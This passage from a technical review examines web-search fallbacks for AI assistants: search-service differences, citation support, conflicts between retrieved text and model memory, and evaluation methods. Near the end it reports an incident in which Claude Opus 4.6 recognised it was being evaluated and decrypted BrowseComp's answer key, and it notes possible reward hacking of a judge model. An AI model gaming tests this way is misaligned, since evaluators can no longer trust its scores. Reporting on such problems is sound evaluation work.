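In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested whether search services are interchangeable, as developers often assume. They gave one GPT-5.4 agent the same 100 questions three times, changing only the search service. The questions came from a benchmark of hard questions for which web results tend to conflict or be unhelpful. A second model judged whether each result contained enough information to answer the question and whether it contradicted the reference answer. One author checked 180 of these judgments and agreed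 with 94% of those that had a clear answer.

| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with support visible before opening a page | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Questions with support found only after opening a page | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Questions on which the agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |
| Questions with at least one contradicting snippet | 27 | 21 | 28 |
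| Contradicting snippets per supporting snippet | 0.92 | 1.87 | 2.59 |
| Median tokens of search results per question | 7,810 | 5,911 | 2,704 |

The search services led to almost equal numbers of correct answers, though with 100 questions the true gap between two services could be nine or ten questions either way. Brave showed the agent supporting evidence on nearly twice as many questions, partly because its snippets are longer. Per 1,000 tokens of search results, however, Firecrawl supported the answer on more questions than Brave.

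Brave's extra evidence didn't produce more correct answers. When supporting evidence was visible before the agent opened a page, the agent got about half the questions right, 14 of 30 with Brave and 8 of 16 with each of the other two services. One question asked how many times Blake Shelton won as a coach on *The Voice* between 2015 and 2023. A Brave snippet listed the five winning seasons, but other snippets gave his nine lifetime wins. The agent answered nine without opening a page, and it gave the same wrong answer with both other services.

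The published counts imply that no single result or page contained enough to answer the question for at least 8 of the 25 correct answers with Brave, 9 of 25 with Tavily and 15 of 26 with Firecrawl. The agent may have combined facts from several pages, since most of the questions need several steps of reasoning, or it may have answered from memory. Counting only correct answers would miss this difference in support between the services.

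The services also helped with different questions. The agent answered 10 questions correctly with all three, 12 with only two and 22 with only one, so at least one service led to a correct answer on 44. A developer using all three couldn't expect to reach 44, because Selvam and Ghosh picked the right answers in hindsight and a real system would have to work out which of the conflicting answers to trust.

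### Do search agents reason from what they find?

Agents trained to search usually write out their reasoning between searches, so researchers can check whether it uses the retrieved text. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, defined three scores, each from 0 to 1:

- **Think-search faithfulness** is the share of searches that follow from a need the agent has just expressed. A language model judges each one.
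- **Information-think faithfulness** is the share of reasoning steps after a search that properly use what the search returned. The judge fails a step that ignores the text, contradicts it or adds unsupported claims.
- **Think-answer faithfulness** is the share of final answers whose wording appears in the reasoning just before them.

The table shows HotpotQA results for 7-billion-parameter models that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. All were trained with rewards for correct answers.

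| Agent | Exact match | Think-search | Information-think | Think-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.485 |
| Search-R1, extra reward for correct format | 43.6% | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 |

In about four of every ten steps, Search-R1 and ReSearch didn't reason properly from what they had just retrieved. They did better on single-fact questions from Natural Questions, where they scored 0.685 and 0.707. The four agents' accuracies were within three points of each other, but their information-think scores, which measure how well they reason from retrieved information, ranged from 0.160 to 0.586. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent uses its evidence.

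An agent with a low score may still have used the text. The version of Search-R1 with the format reward often went straight to its next search without commenting on the results. It may have used them, but a reader couldn't check.

Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with a small extra reward for information-think faithfulness. Across seven benchmarks, faithfulness rose from 0.608 to 0.697 and exact match from 43.1% to 44.7%. The same model supplied this reward and scored the finished agent, so the agent may partly have learned to produce what that model scores highly. When the extra reward applied from the start of training, faithfulness reached 0.766 but exact match was only 43.3%. Zhou and colleagues think the early reward discouraged the agent from trying different strategies.

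### Do cited pages support the claims?

Selvam and Ghosh cite a 2023 audit of AI search products by Liu, Zhang and Liang as early evidence that fluent answers can have incomplete citations. The products have changed a great deal since then. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which 50% to 90% of the statements from models with web access lacked full support in their sources.

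Google's AI Overviews have received the most attention in 2026. They have no private knowledge base, so they show how well a system does when all its evidence comes from the web. The other two audits in the table are *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), a report from an AI company, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026).

| Audit | Questions | Claims checked | Text the judge read | Claims supported |
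|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches, March–April 2026 | 98,020 | Full text of every page the overview cited, except social media | 89.0% |
| Webb | Short factual questions, early 2026 | 4,876 | Only the extracts that Google's links pointed to | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, September 2026 | 12,175 | Pages cited for that statement | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

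Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of support. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any cited page backed it, even in vaguer terms. Webb's judge was given only the linked extract, so it would reject a claim whose evidence was elsewhere on the same page. Agnoli and colleagues used an earlier version of Webb's judge and found it too strict. On a sample of 100 statements, it accepted 54% and human coders accepted 67%. The corrected figure of 56.7% allows for this, but the true value could be between 45% and 69%.

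Support also varied with the question. Health was the best-supported topic in Xu and colleagues' sample, at 94.8%, though that covers only 74 overviews of trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues used questions averaging 44 words from a benchmark of realistic health conversations, and found lower support for the more complex ones. Overviews without citations were also more common for complex questions and for those where a poor answer could do more harm.

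Xu and colleagues sorted the unsupported 11.0% of claims by type. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%. One overview, for example, said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while its own source said the spacecraft would only loop around it. These figures may overstate the problem. The unsupported share would fall to 5.3% if the social media posts that the auditors couldn't read supported every doubtful claim in the overviews citing them. Weather pages also change after Google writes an overview and before an auditor reads them.

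Webb's audit suggests that answers can become more accurate while their sources support them less. Oumi ran the same 158 questions with Gemini 2 and Gemini 3. Between the two, the share of overviews that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The share that were correct but had at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gave the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but they are shares of all 158. Google objected that the benchmark contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches. The sample is also small, and Oumi sells tools for building models like the one it used as a judge.

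### Chatbots and research agents

Chatbots often base a claim on a page they don't cite. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran 1,000 of the users' prompts through the companies' APIs. They looked for each claim's support in the citation next to it, then in the answer's other citations, and then in uncited search results.

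The adjacent citation supported 30% to 46% of claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, uncited search results supported another 14% to 53%, depending on the platform and the setting. At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in anything the search returned. A grounding score based on everything the model retrieved would count claims backed only by uncited results as supported, but a user who follows the links couldn't verify them. *DeepTRACE* (2025) measures this with citation thoroughness, the number of accurate citations given divided by the number the answer could have given.

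Agents can cite real papers that don't fully support their claims, and checking that the links work wouldn't catch these errors. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations to real papers that agents gave for biomedical research questions. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and didn't support it in 15.9%. A second judge put the unsupported share at 10.6%. The rate of full support was 41.2% for DeepSeek-V4 and 29.8% for Qwen3.6.

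When several agents write a report together, a claim can also lose its citation as it passes from one agent to the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a test for finding where this happens. The test compares each agent's output with its inputs, which it assumes are correct. An agent fails if it adds something its inputs don't support or drops a citation attached to a fact it uses.

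Developers can't assume that a model will search the web as the same company's chatbot does. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental-health questions, found that GPT-5.4 mini searched the web for only 50.3% of requests made through OpenAI's developer interface. It answered the rest at full length without citations. It cited 31 websites in the whole audit, and ten destinations accounted for 97.4% of its English citations. ChatGPT cited 641 websites in English alone. An audit of ChatGPT would therefore be a poor guide to a help assistant that calls OpenAI's model as its web fallback.

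### Does support make an answer more accurate?

Individual claims are more often true when a source supports them. Amani and colleagues had a model rate the factual accuracy of ChatGPT's claims out of 5. Claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47, and those without any support averaged 2.84.

For whole answers, the link is much weaker. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between an overview's score and the share of its statements that were supported. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points, and those with citations earned 39.2%. Omissions may be one reason, since they accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and an answer can leave out an important warning even if everything it includes is supported. Google's model may also write much of an overview from memory and add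 links afterwards. The audit doesn't show which explanation is right.

Chatbots that cite sources more often are not necessarily more accurate, either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on news questions. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often (84.7% of responses) but ranked third in accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of responses but ranked fifth, at 85.0%. With only six chatbots, the comparison could miss a moderate relationship.

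Search helped most of the models in Amani and colleagues' test. They reran the prompts on which each model had chosen to search, this time with search turned off. Search raised average factual accuracy from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3, from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok 4.3 and from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek-V4 Flash, but lowered it from 3.41 to 3.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude had searched on 825 of the 1,000 prompts and GPT-5.3 on only 140, so Claude probably searched on many questions it could have answered without searching.

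### When a page contradicts the model's memory

Early studies of what models do when a document contradicts their training gave seemingly conflicting results. In one, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, and in another they followed the document about 96% of the time. *ClashEval*, a 2024 benchmark, helped establish that a model's confidence affects which it follows. Models tend to keep their answers about well-known facts and defer to the text when they are unsure.

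*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) expresses this as a weighted sum. If m(y) is how strongly the model's memory favors answer y, t(y) is how strongly the text favors it, and λ is the weight on memory, the model gives the answer with the highest value of

λ · m(y) + (1 − λ) · t(y)

Suppose a model's memory of similar pumps gives "two years" a score of 0.7 and "five years" 0.1, while the manufacturer's page gives "five years" 0.9 and "two years" 0.05. If the weight on memory, λ, is 0.2, "five years" scores 0.74 and "two years" 0.18. If λ is 0.8, the scores are 0.26 and 0.57, and the model gives the wrong answer even though it read the right page. The formula describes behavior that varies with the question, the wording of the prompt and the order of the passages, and no model contains an explicit λ.

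Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found that models were less likely to repeat a false statement if they had already given their own answer. The experiment paired each of 450 factual questions with one confident but false sentence, such as one giving the wrong name for a film's director. When the sentence came just before the question, GPT-5.5 repeated the false answer 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.1% of the time. When the model answered first and then saw the sentence, the rates fell to 84.0% and 85.1%. Models were also less likely to repeat the false answer when the fact was well known.

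The instructions made a larger difference. The five models in the study followed the document nearly every time when told to answer only from it. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed the document 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

Telling a model to answer only from the supplied text is one of the best ways to stop it from inventing things, as Mohammadi's experiment showed, but in a web fallback it also makes the model repeat false pages. For an obscure product such as the Ardle 3, the model's memory would do little to prevent this.

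Models also seldom tell the user about a conflict. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, selected 86 questions on health, economics and psychology that all five of their models, including GPT-5.4, reliably got right. For each question, a language model wrote a convincing document supporting a wrong answer. When given these documents, the five models adopted the wrong answer in most cases. Across this test and two older ones, they mentioned the conflict in only about a third of responses.

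Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. Gemini and two open-weight models often noted it in their reasoning but left it out of the reply. In a second test with realistic writing tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused high-stakes requests based on a false document, while GPT-5.4 more often did the task and corrected the error.

### The private source or the newer one?

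These experiments test conflicts between a document and a model's memory. A web fallback adds conflicts between the knowledge base and web pages. The simplest rule is to always prefer one source. Tan and colleagues, for example, told HierSearch's planner to trust its local agent over its web agent.

The argument for preferring the private source is that its owner chose the documents and often decides the facts. For example, a company's staff handbook is right about its leave policy even if a web page contradicts it. Private documents are also harder for outsiders to tamper with. Since models follow nearly any confident text, keeping web pages out of the prompt when the knowledge base has an answer removes a source of error that the model would probably not catch.

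The argument for preferring the newer source is that knowledge bases become outdated without anyone noticing. If the Ardle 3's manual did give the warranty but dated from when the term was still three years, the manufacturer's website would be right and the manual wrong. Lewis and colleagues' experiment with old copies of Wikipedia, described earlier, had the same problem on a larger scale.

Search services also differ in how well they handle recent facts. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) compared the search built into five older models with two outside services. On FreshQA, whose questions depend on recent information, accuracy averaged 56.4% without search, 72.6% with built-in search, and 68.0% and 67.3% with the outside services. On a benchmark of more stable facts, the better outside service came within 1.6 points of built-in search. The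 researchers suggest that the model makers have fresher indexes. Even with built-in search, the models got more than a quarter of the FreshQA questions wrong, so always preferring the web would introduce errors.

A recently dated page can still contain old facts. A retailer may update its prices every week but leave an old warranty term in place. In Xu and colleagues' sample, one overview gave the expected finishing time of the 2026 Oscars, but the page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony. The auditors counted the claim as vaguely supported.

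A better rule probably depends on who decides the fact and how often it changes. For cleaning instructions, the Ardle 3's manual should take precedence over a forum post from last week. For the warranty, the manufacturer's current page should take precedence over both the manual and the retailers. To apply this rule, the system has to record each passage's source and date and pass them to the model.

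When no rule settles the matter, the assistant can give both answers and say where each came from. According to *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), earlier researchers recommended one answer per source but found that models rarely reply that way. The paper's method keeps both sources in the answer and lets the developer set in advance how much to trust the text. For the pump, the assistant might reply, "The manual gives three years, but the manufacturer's website now gives five."

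### Unreliable and machine-written pages

The web pages a model receives vary greatly with the search service. Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube were among the most common sites in the results ChatGPT and Grok received, but not among the most common in Claude's. The Decoder reports that Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited of 5,380 sources in Webb's audit. Facebook appeared in 5% of correct answers and 7% of incorrect ones, too small a difference to show that it caused the errors.

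Google filters out much of the material from social media and other sites with little editorial control when it creates AI overviews. Xu and colleagues found that these sites made up 14.2% of the pages cited in overviews but 49.9% of the links on the first page of results. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the cited pages averaged 0.73 and the first-page results averaged 0.61.

Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited pages were less credible than ordinary results. This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that cited pages had an advantage, because Agnoli and colleagues compared the citations with only the top five results. When Xu and colleagues did the same, the advantage disappeared, and the single top result scored higher than the citations. The differences among the top results were small in both audits.

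Those audits rated sources by credibility and type but did not identify pages that a language model had written. Experiments with invented documents suggest that such pages are a particular risk when they are wrong. Jeripity Venkata attributes the different results of the early conflict studies to the quality of the text. Models often resisted passages in which researchers had only swapped one name for another, which left clues that something was wrong, but almost always accepted fluent passages written to support the false answer.

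Luo and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their machine-written documents. The psychology documents misled models most often, and models flagged them least often. The models resisted the obvious false claims in an older benchmark better. Language models can easily produce fluent, plausible text, so fluency is no longer a sign that somebody checked the facts.

The best-tested filters don't address this problem, because they measure relevance. Corrective RAG's filter, for example, would keep a retailer's outdated page about the Ardle 3's warranty because the page is relevant.

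There is less evidence for filtering sources by credibility. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews scored slightly higher when their sources had an identifiable expert author or an official publisher and pointed readers to a doctor (a correlation of 0.10). Overviews scored slightly lower when their sources did better on a checklist about authorship, references, dates and funding (−0.05). Xu and colleagues found little relation between a source's credibility and whether the overview reported it faithfully. Neither team tested whether dropping weaker sources would improve the answers.

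Two other measures have some support. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, the model was less likely to accept a false page if it answered the question before reading the page. Answering first could also make the model reject a correct update, and it would help least with obscure products. Limiting the number of search results may also help. On the benchmark of stable facts, Aboah Boateng and colleagues found that answers improved sharply as the number of results rose from two to between four and six, then leveled off. Adding more would mainly increase the chance that a bad page reaches the model.

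For the Ardle 3, a developer could restrict the fallback to the manufacturer's own website. That would keep out the retailers' outdated pages, but the assistant would find nothing on questions that only other sites answer, such as which shops have the pump in stock.

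## How can the whole pipeline be tested fairly?

A fair test runs the same questions through several versions of the system and scores ordinary questions, knowledge gaps and unanswerable questions separately. None of the evaluations described so far does all of this. Live web search makes fair testing harder because results change from day to day and sometimes contain the benchmark's answers. Most tests also have too few questions. Distinguishing a three-point gain from noise takes about 1,000 questions, or nearly 5,000 if the gain occurs only on knowledge gaps that make up a fifth of the set.

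### Six versions of one system

The test needs these versions:

1. no retrieval, so the model answers from memory
2. knowledge base only
3. web only
4. knowledge base and web together for every question
5. the fallback with its real trigger
6. the fallback with a perfect trigger, which searches the web for exactly those questions that the evaluators know the knowledge base can't answer

All six should use the same model, search engine, judge and rule for labeling refusals. If the system is an agent that picks its own sources, version 5 is the agent with both search tools, and the evaluators create the other versions by taking tools away. Each comparison between two versions then measures one effect:

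| Comparison | Questions | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base only minus no retrieval | Answer in the knowledge base | What the documents add to the model's memory |
| Web only minus knowledge base only | Knowledge gaps | What the web adds when the knowledge base fails |
| Knowledge base only minus web only | Answer in the knowledge base | What an unnecessary web search costs |
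| Real trigger minus knowledge base only | All | What the fallback gains |
| Real trigger minus both together | All | Whether switching beats always searching both |
| Perfect trigger minus real trigger | All | What the trigger's mistakes cost |

The second and third rows give w − m and k − b in the earlier formula for the fallback's gain. If the system keeps the manual's passages in the prompt when it searches the web, version 4 gives a better estimate of b than version 3. Evaluators can then compare the predicted gain with the measured gain. A large mismatch suggests that the trigger sends unusually easy or hard questions to the web.

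The published tests of Corrective RAG's partial versions cover four of the six, but none includes a version with a perfect trigger, so they can't show how much a better grader would improve accuracy.

The no-retrieval version and the knowledge-base-only version can score very differently on gap questions, even though neither is given the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six models on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The models averaged 26.1% without tools, but only 6.2% when they could search a collection from which the researchers had removed every supporting document. (Both are pass@4 scores, which usually count a question as solved if any of four attempts is right.) Failed searches led the models away from answers they could have given from memory. An evaluator who used the no-retrieval score for m would therefore underestimate what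 the web adds.

### Building the three groups of questions

For questions that the knowledge base can answer, a person should mark the passage with the answer. These questions show how often the trigger starts an unnecessary web search. For knowledge gaps, which are used to measure the trigger's recall, evaluators have to check that no passage in the knowledge base answers the question and that at least one web page does. For unanswerable questions, they have to check that no source has the answer, and check again just before the test in case someone has published it since. Even a perfect trigger would send these questions to the web.

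The proportions should come from real users' questions, because machine-written ones greatly exaggerated the need for a second search in Hussain and Nielbo's test.

The first of two ways to create knowledge gaps is to delete the documents that answer a question, as Chandradevan and colleagues did. Evaluators can then run the same question with and without its documents, so the difficulty stays the same. But, as in that experiment, few questions are left after a thorough deletion, and models can often answer those from memory. The deleted facts are also probably easy to find online, especially if they came from Wikipedia, which makes the web fallback look better than it would be for questions about an obscure product.

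The second way is to write new questions about facts that the knowledge base has never contained. *LiveBrowseComp* does this with 335 questions that each depend on something published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test. They started from six continuously updated sources, including records of earthquakes, sports matches and software vulnerabilities, and dropped widely reported events. Three people tried to solve each question using web search, and the researchers discarded it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort on both sets.

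New questions prevent models from answering from memory only for a while, because later models will have learned the facts. They also take a lot of work, and they test only gaps that exist because the information is recent. They don't cover cases like the Ardle 3 warranty, which is missing from the manual because nobody put it there. A set in which every question takes more than half an hour to solve is also very different from what customers ask.

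Both methods need a frozen copy of the knowledge base. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compared copies of software repositories from October 2024 and October 2025. The LangChain repository shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628, and the share of the benchmark's supporting documents that came from it fell from 50.9% to 24.8%. Labels for which questions a knowledge base can answer can therefore be badly wrong a year later.

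### Search results change between runs

*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) ran the same queries about two months apart. For an ordinary search engine, 45% of all the links returned across the two runs appeared in both. For Google's AI Overviews, the figure was 18%. The researchers also asked five AI search systems questions that could be answered yes, no or mixed, then repeated them five minutes later. The verdict changed on 9% to 27% of questions, even with the randomness setting at zero on the systems that have one. Most of these changes would cancel out in an average over many questions, but they add noise to every comparison.

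Web pages also change over time, which affects grounding scores. In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) saved agents' answers to 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip. Their judge compared the claims in each answer with the live pages it cited. The average score was 68.98% at first, 63.01% when they rescored the same answers 20 days later, and 61.42% after 30 days. New runs 30 days apart, each scored promptly, showed no such decline. If evaluators scored saved answers from the pipeline without web fallback in the first week and those from the pipeline with it three weeks later, the delay alone could hide a gain of several points.

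The web keeps changing, but researchers can limit the effect on a comparison. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) recommends running all systems within one short period and releasing the raw search responses. *VistaHop* (2026) records the search provider, the time, the queries and the ranked results. Location also matters, according to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), so all versions should run from the same place. Researchers can put each question through all six versions before moving to the next question. Judges should score grounding against a saved copy of each page, so that later edits don't count against the system.

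Testers can also replay saved search results to make a test repeatable, but only if the system sends exactly the same query again. A differently worded query needs a new search.

### Benchmark answers on the web

Many benchmarks are public, so an agent with web access can find the questions with their answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels of leak:

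- The search results include links to the benchmark itself, such as its page on a data-sharing site.
- The agent retrieves the question's exact wording or source text, without the answer.
- The agent retrieves the question together with its answer.

They tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-source agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical and scientific questions. The third column below counts the questions that the agent retrieved together with their answers.

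| Benchmark | Questions | Answer leaked | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24%) | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (8%) | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3%) | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (3%) | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, subset | 149 | 3 (2%) | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (1%) | 28.5% | 40.6% |

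Leakage was highest for older benchmarks that exam-preparation sites have copied. The leak counts may be slightly low, because the detector found only 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified on Medbullets.

Wang and colleagues report that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%. That figure matches the gap on Humanity's Last Exam between all 149 questions (24.8%) and those without signs of a leak (20.8%). But only three questions had a leaked answer, and marking those three wrong would lower the score by about two points. On MedMCQA, the agent got about 95% of the leaked questions and 85% of the rest right, so leaving out the leaked ones would lower its score by two or three points. Most of the 15-point gain from search on that benchmark therefore seems to be real.

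A high leak rate doesn't always inflate the score. On 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer 60% of the time, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without it.

Test answers leaked online make the fallback's gain look larger because they help only the versions with web access, whereas answers that a model memorized in training can help every version.

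To handle leaked answers on Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks a list of websites, has another model read every transcript for signs of a leak, checks the flagged transcripts by hand and marks confirmed cases wrong (*System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, 2026). On BrowseComp, the same report says, an improved version of this check found three more cases for the best single-agent setup, lowering its score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

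In a multi-agent setup, the check flagged 11 cases. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions, and the agents still got 8 right. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 of 11 answers stayed right. Rerunning a question is fairer than marking it wrong, because an agent that came across a leaked answer might have found the real source anyway.

Blocking known pages may not be enough. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, the model detected that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark as BrowseComp and decrypted the answers. A company can largely avoid these problems by writing its own questions about the Ardle 3 and keeping them private.

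### Replacing the web with a fixed collection

Researchers can also replace the live web with a fixed set of pages. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built the best-known example, *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and had it look for supporting pages. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the evidence and finding more where it fell short. In the end, 830 of the 1,266 questions remained. The researchers added misleading pages found through Google searches, for a total of 100,195 documents.

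Because the collection never changes, researchers can swap one part of the system and know that the part caused the difference. The table shows the accuracy of four 2025 models with two search methods:

| Model | Keyword search | Vector search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |

Better search alone raised accuracy by 14 to 21 points, so comparing two fallback designs that use different search engines can't show which has the better trigger. GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% when researchers gave it all the supporting documents instead of having it search. A seventh version of a fallback test, in which evaluators likewise give the model the right page, would show how many errors come from searching and how many from reading.

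A fixed collection has its own biases. The 830 questions were kept because o3 or a student could find evidence that the researchers could download, so they may be easier than the rest. The collection of 100,000 pages is also far smaller than the web. Chen, Ma and colleagues expanded it to 9.8 million documents and tested two weaker agents. With vector search, Qwen3-32B fell from 10.4% to 7.1% and Search-R1 from 10.4% to 8.3%. With keyword search, both improved slightly.

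Newer versions are much larger. *CORE* (2026) pairs the BrowseComp-Plus questions with a general web collection of 553 million documents, and another 232 questions with 6.1 million Wikipedia articles.

Models can still answer from memory when the collection is fixed, as their BrowseComp scores without tools show. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026) uses invented facts and lets agents search only a closed, invented environment, so no model can have memorized the answers, and the answers never go out of date. But researchers have to write any outdated pages from retailers that they want the test to include.

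To test a fallback, evaluators could use a fixed collection as the web and a small part of it as the knowledge base. That would make tests of all six versions repeatable. They would still need a smaller run on the live web to check that the results carry over.

### DRBench: private documents and the web together

Few benchmarks require both private documents and the web. HierSearch's tests included both, but the web could add little to its local collections. *DRBench* (2025), built by ServiceNow and several Canadian universities, was designed to require the web. Its 100 tasks cover ten areas of business, such as sales, cybersecurity and compliance. Each task gives the agent a role at an invented company and a broad question, such as how a grocery chain can use the US food-tracing rule FSMA 204 to improve food safety and customer trust.

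The researchers chose a dated public web page for each task and extracted facts from it. They then hid related facts about the company in emails, chats, spreadsheets and slides, along with irrelevant facts as distractors. Across the 100 tasks, an agent has 1,093 facts to find, which the benchmark calls insights. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, scores each report in four ways:

- **Insight recall** is the share of the required facts that appear in the report. The judge reads only as many of the report's findings as there are required facts, plus five, so an agent can't score well by copying everything.
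- **Factuality** is the share of findings that the cited source supports.
- **Distractor avoidance** is 100% minus the share of irrelevant planted facts that the report includes.
- **Report quality** is an average of six ratings, for qualities such as depth and coherence.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four scores, so it stays low if any one of them is low. The judge agreed with people about whether a finding matched a required fact on 91.3% of 264 findings (kappa 0.683).

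The first two rows of results are for agents that had to find files through the company's applications. The others received the files directly.

| System | Insight recall | Factuality | Distractor avoidance | Report quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRBench's own agent, GPT-4o, via applications | 16.0 | 60.4 | 96.5 | 90.1 | 39.7 |
| DRBench's own agent, GPT-5, via applications | 36.5 | 72.1 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 63.8 |
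| DRBench's own agent, GPT-5 | 38.9 | 75.8 | 95.5 | 92.2 | 66.4 |
| Perplexity | 34.2 | 76.1 | 96.1 | 87.4 | 62.3 |
| Gemini | 40.9 | 81.3 | 96.4 | 91.5 | 68.9 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (GPT-5) | 42.0 | 83.6 | 96.9 | 93.0 | 70.4 |

These are 2025 models, and current ones would probably score higher. Even the best system found well under half of the required facts. The systems score about the same on distractor avoidance and report quality, and a report with no findings would avoid every distractor. Recall and factuality are therefore the most informative scores.

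No agent found the required facts on the public web, which is the most relevant result for a web fallback. The private files in the grocery task never mention FSMA 204, and the agents searched for phrases such as "food safety best practices" instead of looking up the rule. *DRBench* attributes this to agents failing to notice that the information was missing, the same weakness that makes triggers unreliable. The scoring may also be partly responsible, because an agent that found a different, equally useful fact about the rule would get no credit.

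DRBench can't replace the six-version test. The paper doesn't compare agents with and without web access, and the benchmark has no group of unanswerable questions.

### How many questions are enough?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two versions:

n = 7.85 × V / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and V is the variance of the difference between the two versions' scores on a question. If answers are scored as right or wrong, V is almost equal to the share of questions that exactly one version gets right. The factor 7.85 ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ.

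In Miller's example, V is 1/9, so the versions disagree on about 11% of questions. To detect a three-point gain:

n = 7.85 × 0.111 / 0.03² ≈ 969

Both versions must answer the same questions. Questions that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, so comparing the versions question by question removes much of the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends this as a general rule. If each version answered a separate set, Miller's example would need about 1,450 questions per version.

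If only a fifth of the questions are knowledge gaps, detecting a three-point gain on those still takes 969 gap questions, so the full set needs 969 / 0.2 ≈ 4,850 questions. Using the overall average doesn't reduce that number, because a three-point gain on a fifth of the questions is only a 0.6-point gain overall. Detecting the overall gain takes about 4,900 questions if the two versions agree on everything outside the gaps, and about 24,200 if they disagree on 11% of all questions.

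Evaluators can avoid collecting thousands of questions by writing 969 gap questions and weighting the results for gap and ordinary questions by their shares of real traffic. They also need enough ordinary questions to detect the harm from unnecessary searches. Ordinary questions are 80% of the traffic in this example, so a loss of only 0.75 points on them cancels a three-point gain on gap questions. If the versions disagree on 2% of ordinary questions, detecting that loss takes about 2,800 ordinary questions.

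Adding a fallback to a system with many gaps often produces a much larger gain, which a few dozen gap questions are enough to detect. The large samples are needed to compare two triggers or to check whether a fallback does slight harm. With V at 1/9, a test on Krishnan's 50 questions could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. Tests on HierSearch's sets of 340 to 400 questions could detect differences of about five points, so most of the drops measured when its web agent was removed are too small to distinguish from noise.

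Random variation between runs raises the number of questions needed. In another of Miller's examples, the randomness in each version's answers quadruples V, which raises the number from 969 to 3,876. Running every question ten times in each version lowers it to 1,260, but requires 12,600 answers per version instead of 3,876. Repeating questions makes sense when good ones are hard to write and answers are easy to generate.

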